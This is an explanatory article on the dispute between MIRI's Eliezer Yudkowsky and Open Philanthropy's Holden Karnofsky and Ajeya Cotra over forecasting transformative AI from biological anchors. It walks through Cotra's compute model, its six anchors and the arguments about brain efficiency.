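# The dispute between MIRI and Open Philanthropy researchers over forecasting AI from biological anchors

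## The people, the texts and the terms

Biological anchors are estimates of how much computation happens in a brain, over a childhood or across all of evolution. Forecasters use them to guess how much computation people will need to build a machine as capable as a human, and from that, when they will build it. The roboticist Hans Moravec reasoned this way in 1988. The most elaborate attempt is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, known as Bio Anchors. Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, and estimated a 50% chance that AI would transform the world by about 2050.

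In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attacked this whole way of forecasting in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a long imaginary conversation subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied within the month that most of the criticism did not apply, because Bio Anchors sets loose bounds on the date rather than pinpointing it. Both men cared about the date because they feared that very capable AI could be catastrophic. They wanted research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, to succeed before such AI arrived.

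### The terms

Yudkowsky writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. Cotra forecast transformative AI (TAI), which she defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A single machine as intelligent as a person would probably qualify. A group of narrower systems that together transform the economy might also qualify, though none of them would be AGI. The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022), notes that Cotra thought the group of systems might be the more likely route. She still modelled the single machine because she thought its cost was a useful bound. Yudkowsky treats her date as a date for AGI, and the difference matters little for most of the arguments.

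Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures a total and FLOP per second measures a rate, like distance and speed. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander puts the total for creating GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, at about 10^23 FLOP, a 1 followed by 23 zeros. A supercomputer that does 10^17 FLOP per second would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to do that much work at full speed. People count numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and an estimate that is off by a factor of three is good.

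GPT-3 consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training a model means adjusting its parameters repeatedly until its predictions fit the examples, and running it means using the trained parameters to produce an answer. Training takes vastly more computation. Alexander (2022) estimates that the kind of computer that runs GPT-3 would have needed tens or hundreds of years to train it. Moravec compared the speed of computers with the speed of the brain, a measure of the computation needed to run a model. Cotra estimated training compute, the total FLOP used to create a model, so her figure is many orders of magnitude larger.

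Her answer to "when?" is a timeline distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible year of arrival. Suppose a forecaster holds the following views, which are made up for illustration.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 20% | 30% |
| 2041 to 2050 | 20% | 50% |
| 2051 to 2070 | 20% | 70% |
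| 2071 to 2100 | 15% | 85% |
| After 2100, or never | 15% | |

This forecaster's median is 2050, meaning she thinks AGI is 50% likely to arrive by then, not that it will arrive that year. She gives the decade before 2050 only a 20% chance, and arrival in 2035 or 2080 would not show that her forecast was wrong. She cannot give an average year because she assigns some probability to AGI never arriving. A second forecaster could have the same median but put 90% on the years from 2045 to 2055, which would be a far bolder claim. Cotra's distribution is wide. In Alexander's summary, she gave TAI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky rounds her median to 2050.

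### The people and their employers

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017. It belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Alexander (2022) put its wealth at $20 billion and guessed that it held most of the money in AI safety. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

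A funder of that size can use a forecast of when AGI will arrive to decide which research to support. Research that needs thirty years to produce results makes sense if AGI is fifty years away, but not if it is ten years away. Alexander thought Cotra's report would probably affect millions of dollars in grants. But he doubted that many decisions depended on it, because he didn't know of many thirty-year projects competing with five-year ones for money.

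MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was much smaller. Yudkowsky had co-founded it under another name in 2000, and its staff did mostly theoretical research on alignment. He was 42 when he wrote the dialogue and had been arguing in public about the arrival of machine intelligence since he was 16. Alexander credits him with founding the field.

Cotra was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI and then ran an alignment non-profit, helped her with the report. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, had estimated how much computation the human brain does, and she started from his estimate. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy and was its chief executive, a post he later shared.

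All three have since left Open Philanthropy. According to her METR staff page, *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra led the funder's technical AI safety programme in 2024. She now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, where she focuses on the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Karnofsky helped to run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 and then went to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, as Open Philanthropy announced. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that he joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025. There he works on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Carlsmith wrote in November 2025 that he too was leaving for Anthropic, to help design the character of its model, Claude.

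### The order of events

In his 2020 report, Carlsmith concluded that the brain probably does between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. Cotra's draft followed the same year. Open Philanthropy described it as informal, which Alexander (2022) thought odd for a 169-page document that was likely to influence so much spending.

In November 2021 Karnofsky published an essay for sceptics, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. It contained his main defence, so he did not retreat to that position in response to Yudkowsky's attack, a dialogue published in December. On 23 December Yudkowsky added a link at the foot of the dialogue to Karnofsky's answer, *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021).

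At that point Cotra's median was 2052 and Karnofsky's was about 2060, so Karnofsky was defending a report whose headline date he thought rather early. Yudkowsky refused to name a year, saying that doing so harms the mind, but he conceded that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". Karnofsky read the dialogue as implying a median between 2025 and 2040.

Alexander's February 2022 review brought the dispute to a much wider readership. Later that year, two years after her draft, Cotra published an update that moved her median forecast earlier, to 2040. In February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander compared her inputs with what AI companies had since spent and built.

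### Yudkowsky's dialogue

Yudkowsky wrote his criticism as a series of scenes dated from 1988 to 2020. In most of them, a forecaster presents a date or a quantity of computation derived from biology, and a character called Eliezer argues that the exercise is worthless. Some of the material is invented and some is documented, so anyone quoting the scenes needs to know which is which.

The 1988 scene is imaginary. Moravec's book *Mind Children* is real, but Yudkowsky was eight when it came out and never had this argument with Moravec. He gives the character Eliezer his own 2021 reasoning habits but not his knowledge of later events. In the 1999 scene he presents a forecast by "a certain teenaged futurist" (Yudkowsky himself), who had thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human reach. The scene set around 2004 recounts a question that Yudkowsky says he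 really asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil after a talk, and he labels both speakers "actual". The scene set around 2006 has an unnamed "Somebody on the Internet" who has added up all the computation in evolution and reached 10^43 operations, though Yudkowsky says in a note that he forgets the exact figure.

In the last and longest scene, set in 2020, a character called OpenPhil presents and defends Cotra's report. Yudkowsky wrote all of this character's lines, and nobody at Open Philanthropy is on record as having said them. At one point he gives up guessing what OpenPhil would say. OpenPhil claims that the model fits past progress well, Eliezer asks how, and Yudkowsky replaces the answer with a note that Eliezer "cannot predict what they will say here". But late in the scene OpenPhil catches Eliezer in what looks like a contradiction, and Yudkowsky grants that the objection is partly fair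 and revises his stated opinion.

Karnofsky still thought the device was misleading. He complained that several of OpenPhil's lines give the impression that Cotra assumed AI would arrive through present-day machine learning, although she had discussed other routes and said how they would affect her estimate. About half of his *Reply* is quotation, because he had often seen critics mischaracterise the work they criticise and wanted to avoid doing so himself.

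Chris Humbali, another invented speaker, appears in several scenes and urges Eliezer to be humbler. His main argument is that anyone who admits he might be wrong should shift his estimate towards Open Philanthropy's. At the close, the OpenPhil character asks whether Yudkowsky thinks Open Philanthropy argues like this. Yudkowsky answers "Good heavens, no!" and explains that he made Humbali a separate character for that reason. He had the argument in mind because one effective altruist had seemed puzzled, and even offended, that he did not defer to Open Philanthropy. He adds that Open Philanthropy had kept mostly to the substance of the question, which he calls a more dignified stance than his own.

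The tone put many readers off. One commenter under the dialogue thought the content important but found it very hard to get through because of the condescension. Another objected that much of Yudkowsky's rhetorical force came from talking down to a deliberately stupid character. At least one reader enjoyed the manner and found that it made a long text easier. Alexander describes the comments as "pretty negative" overall, even though they were on LessWrong, a site Yudkowsky founded. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both organisations, criticised the substance instead. In the comment with the most votes, he argued that computation should be central to such forecasts because it has changed far more than any other input.

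### The questions in dispute

Once the characters and the tone are set aside, these disagreements remain:

- Do brains and evolution tell us anything about how much computation the first AGI will need?
- Can a forecaster treat the invention of new methods as a steady saving of computation, or does a really new method make the whole calculation irrelevant?
- Does it count against Bio Anchors that its median fell about thirty years ahead, which is where the writer Charles Platt's half-joking law puts every forecast of strong AI?
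- Does the model at least give a soft upper bound, a date by which one known route would probably have led to AGI if that route works, and which a cheaper route could bring forward?
- Should people who are unsure of the date spread their probability widely, and does doing so push their median later?
- When the inputs are this uncertain, does an explicit model deserve more trust than the intuition of someone who has thought about the subject for decades?
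- How much should a rough date, or a refusal to give one, affect the choice of alignment research?

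## How the biological anchors model turns computation into dates

Most of those disagreements concern specific steps in Cotra's calculation. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and how much the biggest spender could afford in each year up to 2100. The requirement falls as methods improve. The amount the spender can afford rises as computing gets cheaper and budgets grow, and at some point it exceeds the requirement. Cotra's uncertainty about the requirement spanned many orders of magnitude, so she ran the comparison for a distribution of requirements and obtained, for each year, a probability that training the model would be affordable.

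### The speed of the brain

The calculation begins with the speed of the human brain in FLOP per second. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate this speed.

One method estimates the figure by counting the signals that neurons send one another across junctions called synapses. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second, which makes roughly 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, a computer needs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second to match the brain. Another method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina, and scales the computer's requirement up to the size of the whole brain. A third method uses physics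 to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith also considered how much information the brain's parts send to one another, since the amount of communication inside a machine is evidence of how much it computes.

He judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, and unlikely that a machine would need more than 10^21. Nobody has measured the brain's own computation in FLOP, and his range of 10^13 to 10^17 allows for his estimate being a hundred times too high or too low.

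In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) took 10^15 FLOP per second as her central estimate of the brain's computing power. She assumed her hypothetical machine would run at ten times that rate, 10^16, because she thought the network designs of 2020 were somewhat cruder than the brain's.

### From running a model to training it

The cost of running a machine does not settle the cost of training it. Cotra links the two by counting a machine's work in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the processing that takes the place of a second of human thought, however fast the machine gets through it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a person reading at normal speed would need about 3,000 years to get through them. In these units, her formula is:

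training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per example) × (number of examples)

A model with more parameters to adjust needs more examples to learn from. Cotra used existing models to derive a rule of about 1,700 × P^0.8 examples, where P is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as many examples. To find P, she noted that typical networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and that a machine working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second. A machine that runs at 10^16 FLOP per second would then have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

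An error in the estimate of the brain's computing speed is roughly squared in the training total. If the machine needs ten times the computation to run, it also has ten times the parameters and needs more training examples, so Cotra estimates that training takes about a hundred times the computation.

The remaining term, subjective seconds per example, is the effective horizon. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. A model that learns to predict the next word gets immediate feedback on each prediction, so its horizon can be about a second. Her argument for a much longer horizon starts from the premise that a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, because it would either replace people in a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of science. The standard training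 method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts parameters by the same fixed rule for every example and needs far more experience than people do. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft, on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players train for a few years.

Cotra doubted that researchers would write a much better rule by hand. She expected them to use the crude rule to find a model with its own, better way of learning, a process called meta-learning. Natural selection seems to have done something similar over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years. If it takes a generation to see which of two animals learns better, it may take as long to compare two models.

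Cotra also had reasons to expect a shorter horizon. People can reward a model immediately for steps they know will help later. Researchers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills carry over from short tasks to long ones, and a habit that takes a long time to play out may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. In one toy model, Cotra gave a fixed share of the training data to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon was 4.4 years with a share of 20% and 15 minutes with a share of 80%. She found that differing intuitions about the horizon were an important source of disagreement about dates among the people she talked to.

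Cotra tested the formula on a modest case, a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and an effective horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. The formula gives about 65 billion examples and about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, her rather optimistic price for 2020, the training would cost $200 million. She was not surprised that nobody had spent this much on a model with so little commercial value.

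### The six anchors

Bio Anchors has six anchors, though some later accounts mention five. An explainer by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, also lists six, and Cotra checked that explainer. Three of the six use the formula with a brain-sized network and differ only in the effective horizon. The other three start from a child's development, the human genome and the history of evolution.

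The three neural-network anchors differ in how much subjective time each training example takes. The short horizon ranges from 1 to 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The medium horizon ranges from 1,000 to a million seconds, about a week and a half, with a median of nearly nine hours. The long horizon ranges from a million to a billion seconds, with a median of about a year. Its upper end is 32 years, longer than people in the ancestral environment needed to grow up and reproduce. The median training requirements are 10^31 FLOP for the short horizon, 3 × 10^34 for the medium and 10^38 for the long. Cotra combined separate distributions for each term in the formula, so multiplying her central values does not reproduce her medians exactly. For the medium horizon, it gives about 2 × 10^35 FLOP, several times her median.

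**The lifetime anchor.** A brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second does 10^24 FLOP in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand because the models of 2020 already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, and because babies may be born knowing something about faces, objects and language. Christiano had also found that human inventions tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. The resulting median was 10^27 FLOP.

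Cotra had a commercial reason to doubt that such a low figure was right. AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million, and many companies could have paid for a training run a thousand times larger. If such a run would produce a transformative model, she reasoned, some company would probably have done it, or would at least have built something of huge economic value on the way. She therefore gave zero probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and raised the lifetime median to 10^28 FLOP.

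**The genome anchor.** The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and Cotra took one parameter for each byte. She kept the running speed at 10^16 FLOP per second and assumed a horizon of one to 32 years. A machine with so few parameters needs few examples, so the median estimate is only 3 × 10^33 FLOP despite the long horizon. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a network, since it would need over a million times more computation per parameter than existing ones. She also applied her video-game test. A mouse's genome is about the same size as ours, so if genome size determined the computation needed, a model that learns new games quickly would cost less than $3 million to train, and somebody would probably have made one. She gave the anchor some weight anyway, because genome size might indicate how much of a large network's training has to use long examples.

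The evolution anchor estimates the total computation done by nervous systems since they appeared about 600 million years (roughly 10^16 seconds) ago. Cotra based the rate of computation on nematodes, tiny worms that number around 10^21 at any time. At 10,000 FLOP per second each, they together do 10^25 FLOP per second, about as much as all the human brains alive today. Multiplying by the number of seconds gives 10^41 FLOP.

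Secondary accounts sometimes put the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP. That number may come from Ege Erdil's estimate for simulating the whole Earth by a thermodynamic method, which *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists as 10^45 FLOP. Cotra's figure covers only the computation in animals' nervous systems.

Cotra thought people could find intelligence with less computation than evolution used, because natural populations are larger than such a search needs and survival is a noisy test of ability. She did not lower her median estimate for the evolution anchor to reflect this, because she had also left out the precursors of neurons and the chemistry inside the smallest animals, which would have raised it. She let the two adjustments offset each other, which she called a fudge. She had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

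Cotra then weighted the anchors by how likely she thought each was to describe the smallest sufficient amount of computation.

| Anchor | Where the total comes from | Median training FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
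| Genome | One parameter per byte of genome, examples lasting years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor | No estimate | 10% |

She set the weights for the two largest amounts of computation by subtraction. She thought it about 80% likely that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, and about 90% likely that the evolution amount or less would be. Once she had chosen weights for the four smaller amounts, which add up to 65%, the long horizon got 15% and evolution 10%. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she thought the techniques for shortening examples would probably succeed in part.

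The last row is Cotra's 10% allowance for the approach failing at any feasible scale. When she worked out dates, she assumed that this 10% would mean no transformative AI before 2100. She could see a case for raising it to 25%, but she did not see how anyone could defend 50% or more. AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft with less computation than all the animals of the distant past did in a single second, and the earliest animals with neurons probably resembled tiny jellyfish.

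### Price, spending and better methods

Three further inputs turn these totals into years. The first is the price of computation. Cotra started from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020 and assumed that this figure would double every two and a half years, reaching 4 × 10^17 by 2025. She put the limit at 10^24 FLOP per dollar, which this trend would reach in about 2078.

To estimate willingness to spend, Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, a thousand times AlphaStar's cost, and that this figure would then double every two and a half years until it reached 1% of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the largest economy. She based the 1% on what countries had spent on earlier megaprojects and assumed that the economy would grow by 3% a year. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so the limit was about $210 billion then and would be near $470 billion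 by 2047, when spending would reach it.

The third input is algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the required computation every two to three years, a rate that *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* traces to recent observed progress. She also capped the total improvement possible by 2100 under each anchor.

### Finding the crossing year

For example, the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, has a median requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods. If algorithmic progress halves that requirement every two and a half years, the middle of Cotra's range, it falls fourfold every five years. Over the same period, the price and spending assumptions each quadruple the amount of affordable computation, so together they raise it sixteenfold.

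| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest training budget | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^33 |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10^18 | $4 billion | 6.4 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10^18 | $16 billion | 1.0 × 10^29 | 4.7 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $64 billion | 1.6 × 10^30 | 1.2 × 10^32 |
| 2045 | 1.0 × 10^20 | $256 billion | 2.6 × 10^31 | 2.9 × 10^31 |
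| 2050 | 4.1 × 10^20 | $510 billion (the ceiling) | 2.1 × 10^32 | 7.3 × 10^30 |

The affordable amount of computation is nearly twenty million times too small in 2025 and about 10% too small in 2045, and it overtakes the requirement later that year. If the requirement halved every two years, this would happen in 2043, and if it halved every three years, around 2047.

Changing the required computation by a factor of ten moves the date by only a few years. Before spending reaches its ceiling, the gap between required and affordable computation shrinks eightfold every two and a half years, so it shrinks tenfold in a little under three. If the medium-horizon anchor required ten times more computation, 3 × 10^35 FLOP, its date would move from 2045 to 2048, and with ten times less it would move to 2042. Once the budget can grow only as fast as the economy, each further factor of ten takes about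 four years.

Even so, Carlsmith's range is wide enough to change the forecast date. If the brain's speed were 10^13 or 10^17 FLOP per second, a hundredfold below or above the central value, the training requirement would fall or rise by a factor of about 10^4, and the medium-horizon crossing would move to about 2034 or 2060.

The assumed growth rates can matter as much as the anchors. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked experienced forecasters to estimate several of Cotra's inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that when analysts put these estimates into her model, most of the difference from her results came from two rates, the fall in the price of computation and the growth in spending. The forecasters' median estimate was that spending would double every 8.4 years. Changing only the spending rate to match this estimate in the example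 above delays the crossing to about 2051.

### The result

A single crossing year doesn't give a probability, because each anchor's median is the middle of a distribution spread over many orders of magnitude. For each year, Cotra took the fraction of each anchor's distribution that lay below the affordable amount of computation, multiplied it by the anchor's weight and added up the results. In 2045 the affordable amount is close to the medium-horizon anchor's median, so about half of that distribution lies below it, and the anchor's 30% weight adds about 15 percentage points to that year's total. By then, anchors with lower medians contribute most of their weight, and the long-horizon and evolution anchors contribute little.

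Alexander quoted these totals as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave them as roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She added that they had been close to her overall view at the time, which also took into account other ways of thinking about the question.

The anchors help explain the early and late figures. The largest affordable run in 2031 is about 10^28 FLOP. Algorithmic progress since 2020 would make it equivalent to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, which is more than the lifetime median but far less than the short-horizon one. Most of the 10% must therefore come from the lifetime anchor and the low end of the short-horizon anchor. By 2100, with prices at their limit and a budget of about $2.2 trillion, the largest affordable run is around 2 × 10^36 FLOP. The evolution median is still about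 50,000 times larger, and Cotra limits how far better methods can close that gap. The remaining gap and the 10% that she set aside keep the probability from getting close to 100%.

### What the probability refers to

The result is the probability that someone can afford the necessary computation by a given year. Cotra uses this as a proxy for the probability that TAI has arrived by then, as she said when discussing the report in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Her requirement assumes that researchers have suitable data and training environments and have spent two to five years working out how to use them. If these conditions aren't met, or if nobody chooses to spend the money, TAI could arrive after the computation becomes affordable. It could also arrive before then, by a route that needs less computation and that the anchors leave out.

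In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that introduced the report on LessWrong, Cotra described her numerical estimates as "very much in flux" and said many of the inputs were poorly pinned down. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that she had spent most of her time on the 2020 requirement and relatively little on prices, spending and algorithmic progress. She said she had thought least about algorithmic progress. In the example above, if methods stopped improving after 2020 and everything else stayed the same, the crossing would move from 2045 to about 2066.

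## Whether brains and evolution tell us how much computation AGI needs

Cotra based all six of her estimates of the computation AGI needs on biology. Yudkowsky's central objection is that biology gives almost no evidence about that requirement, because brains and machines use computation too differently for the amount one needs to indicate the amount the other needs. He thinks more careful estimates would not have solved this problem. Karnofsky thinks the comparison is rough but informative.

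### Three factors

Both sides expect the affordable computation to overtake a falling requirement at some point. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky asks what a forecaster would have to know to find the crossing. Let C(t) be the computation available in year t, K(t) what people know in that year about cognition and algorithms, and R(K) the computation needed by people who know K. AGI becomes possible in the first year in which C(t) ≥ R(K(t)). His argument then runs as follows:

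1. The date depends on C, K and R together.
2. Forecasters can graph C. They have no good measure of K, and they know almost nothing about R.
3. Ignorance of any one of the three is enough to defeat a forecast of the date.
4. Biology does not supply R. It offers one data point about what evolution needed, and evolution's methods were very unlike ours.
5. So a date that someone works out from C and a biological figure is worthless.

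He compares such a forecaster to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there. He thinks we can predict that AGI will arrive eventually, since C keeps rising and R(K) keeps falling, but he denies that anyone can say when.

Yudkowsky illustrates the third step with Moore's law of mad science, a joke according to which the IQ a person needs to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If aliens assured us that this law was true, we would know that the problem was getting worse, but not when the world would end, because we wouldn't know the required IQ today. Late in the dialogue he imagines somebody who calculates that the required IQ is now 200 and that the smartest people have about 190, and concludes that the danger begins in fifteen years. Yudkowsky calls the 200 garbage. He says that estimating it in several different ways and putting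 wide margins around each answer would not help, and he thinks the same of Cotra's six anchors.

The joke works because nobody has any evidence about the IQ needed to destroy the world. If somebody could show that it now lies between 200 and 260, the law would put the danger between 15 and 105 years away, which is vague but worth knowing. The third step is therefore too strong. A forecaster who knows R to within several orders of magnitude gets a wide range of dates, but in Cotra's model a tenfold error in R moves the crossing by only about three years until spending reaches its ceiling. One commenter under the dialogue similarly argued that, although we don't know how efficiently our machines will use computation compared with the brain, a forecaster can assign probabilities to the possible values, as with other uncertain quantities.

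Shulman defends graphing C by arguing that computation deserves the most attention because it has grown so much more than the number of researchers. Another commenter objected that the number of researchers indicates how fast K is growing, so a steady workforce can still produce a great deal of new knowledge. Shulman answered that experiments running old software on new hardware, and new software on old hardware, can separate the two contributions, and that they tend to show hardware contributing more of the improvement. If he is right, C explains much of the past progress, but we still can't infer R from it, so the argument depends on the fourth step.

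### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky defends the fourth step by comparing computation to energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Neurons use it to pump ions across their membranes, and chips use it to push current through transistors. Yudkowsky expects AGI to use computation just as differently from the brain. He thinks forecasting AGI from computation seems more sensible than forecasting it from wattage only because nobody knows the details of how brains compute or how the first AGI will. He writes that "An unknown key does not open an unknown lock", meaning that we shouldn't assume two things are related just because we are ignorant of both.

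He also thinks that anyone who learned exactly how brains and the first AGI use computation would be struck by the differences and give up the comparison. Since we can foresee this, he argues, we should already trust the comparison less.

In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky accepts the analogy as a challenge and describes a world in which he would take a forecast from wattage seriously. In that world:

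- people have a reasonable measure of power that leaves out gross waste and counts what goes into computing;
- AI performance seems to improve systematically as this kind of power increases;
- machines are only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power;
- AI systems are only now starting to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered in evolution and which programmers never managed to describe in explicit rules;
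- AI seems to have reached roughly insect-like abilities at around the time its power reached an insect's;
- nobody has an obviously better measure with the same properties.

Karnofsky evidently thinks computation comes close to meeting these conditions. Power does not, and he names computation as the better measure because he thinks extra power would mainly be used for extra computation. More generally, he thinks scientists are more likely to match the brain in how well they use computation, which depends on software, than in how well they use power, which depends on hardware.

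Yudkowsky's analogy with the brain's power consumption does not refute forecasts based on its computation. He claims that arguments from comparable resources must be invalid in general, since one of them leads to an absurd conclusion, but we can reject the wattage forecast because it has already failed. Electronic computers have used far more than 20 watts since the 1940s, and for decades they could not recognise a face. Machines reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed only in 2008, and Karnofsky's examples of success in vision and speech came soon afterwards. That is some evidence that computation and ability are connected, though methods and data were improving over the same years. The details that researchers learned in that period also made Karnofsky take the comparison with the brain more seriously, whereas Yudkowsky says that learning the details would make it less convincing.

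Karnofsky's conditions support a weaker version of the analogy by showing that more computation goes with more ability. But Cotra needs to know how many machine operations match one brain operation, and the conditions don't establish that. Only the comparison with insects bears on this rate, and Karnofsky hedges it with "it also looked like." Insects are also very different from people, so a rate that held for them might not hold for us.

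Yudkowsky tells the imaginary Moravec that if having as much computation as an animal were enough, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at matching the agility and eyesight of spiders. This is a good argument against Moravec, who counted only the computation needed to run a mind, but a poor one against Cotra, who would not have expected the computers of 1988 to be able to train a system with a spider's abilities.

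The brain's useful power is also harder to measure than the figure of 20 watts suggests. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025), the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues concluded that demanding mental tasks use only about 5% more energy than rest, so most of the 20 watts goes to something other than the task at hand. Similarly, some unknown share of the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second may have nothing to do with the abilities that a forecaster wants to reproduce.

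### Whether a machine could need less computation than a brain

Yudkowsky is confident that people who really understood minds could build one as capable as a human's that does fewer operations per second than the brain uses.

One reason is that neurons are slow. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that the brain does any perceptual task in no more than 100 successive steps. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast processor can do the work of many slow ones by taking their operations in turn, but the reverse isn't possible when each step needs the result of the one before. Yudkowsky imagines a spreadsheet on a computer that runs at 100 cycles a second. It might need a billion processors to be usable, although a spreadsheet doesn't inherently need much computation.

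He makes a similar argument about precision. Transistors add two 16-bit numbers exactly, but synapses are so noisy that a brain would need more synapses than a chip needs transistors to do the same sum.

Yudkowsky also thinks the brain wastes energy. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, may be close to 100% efficient, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and every cell depends on it. A neuron has to pump thousands of ions back out of each stretch of its fibres before it can send another signal, and he estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. The brain's software for general intelligence is much younger than neurons, so he expects it to reach less than 1% of the theoretical best efficiency.

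All of this concerns what is possible in principle. Yudkowsky tells Moravec that the AGI people actually build could use less hardware than a human or more, and that we can't even call the two equally likely. Karnofsky reads him as expecting software more than a hundred times as efficient as the brain's, and says he wouldn't bet on that for any AGI built in the coming decades. The in-principle claim helps us forecast a date only if we also know how soon engineers will find the efficient designs, which takes us back to K.

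The half-million figure drew a long technical dispute. Jacob Cannell, who says he has spent most of his effort studying neuroscience, deep learning and graphics processors, argued in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the energy limit for a machine of its size. The limit is based on Rolf Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. Cannell points out that the usual form of this minimum applies only to a switch that fails half the time or takes infinitely long, and that reliable switches need more energy. Sending signals also takes energy, and on his account every nanometre or so of wire uses about as much as a switch. He multiplied this energy by the total length of the brain's wiring and a rate of about 10 bits per second, and got between 0.1 and 1 watt.

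He then treated each synapse as a small analogue device that multiplies two numbers to about 8-bit precision. Each multiplication needs around 100,000 charge carriers, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. He estimates that the brain actually uses about 10 watts, so the gap can't be as large as half a million.

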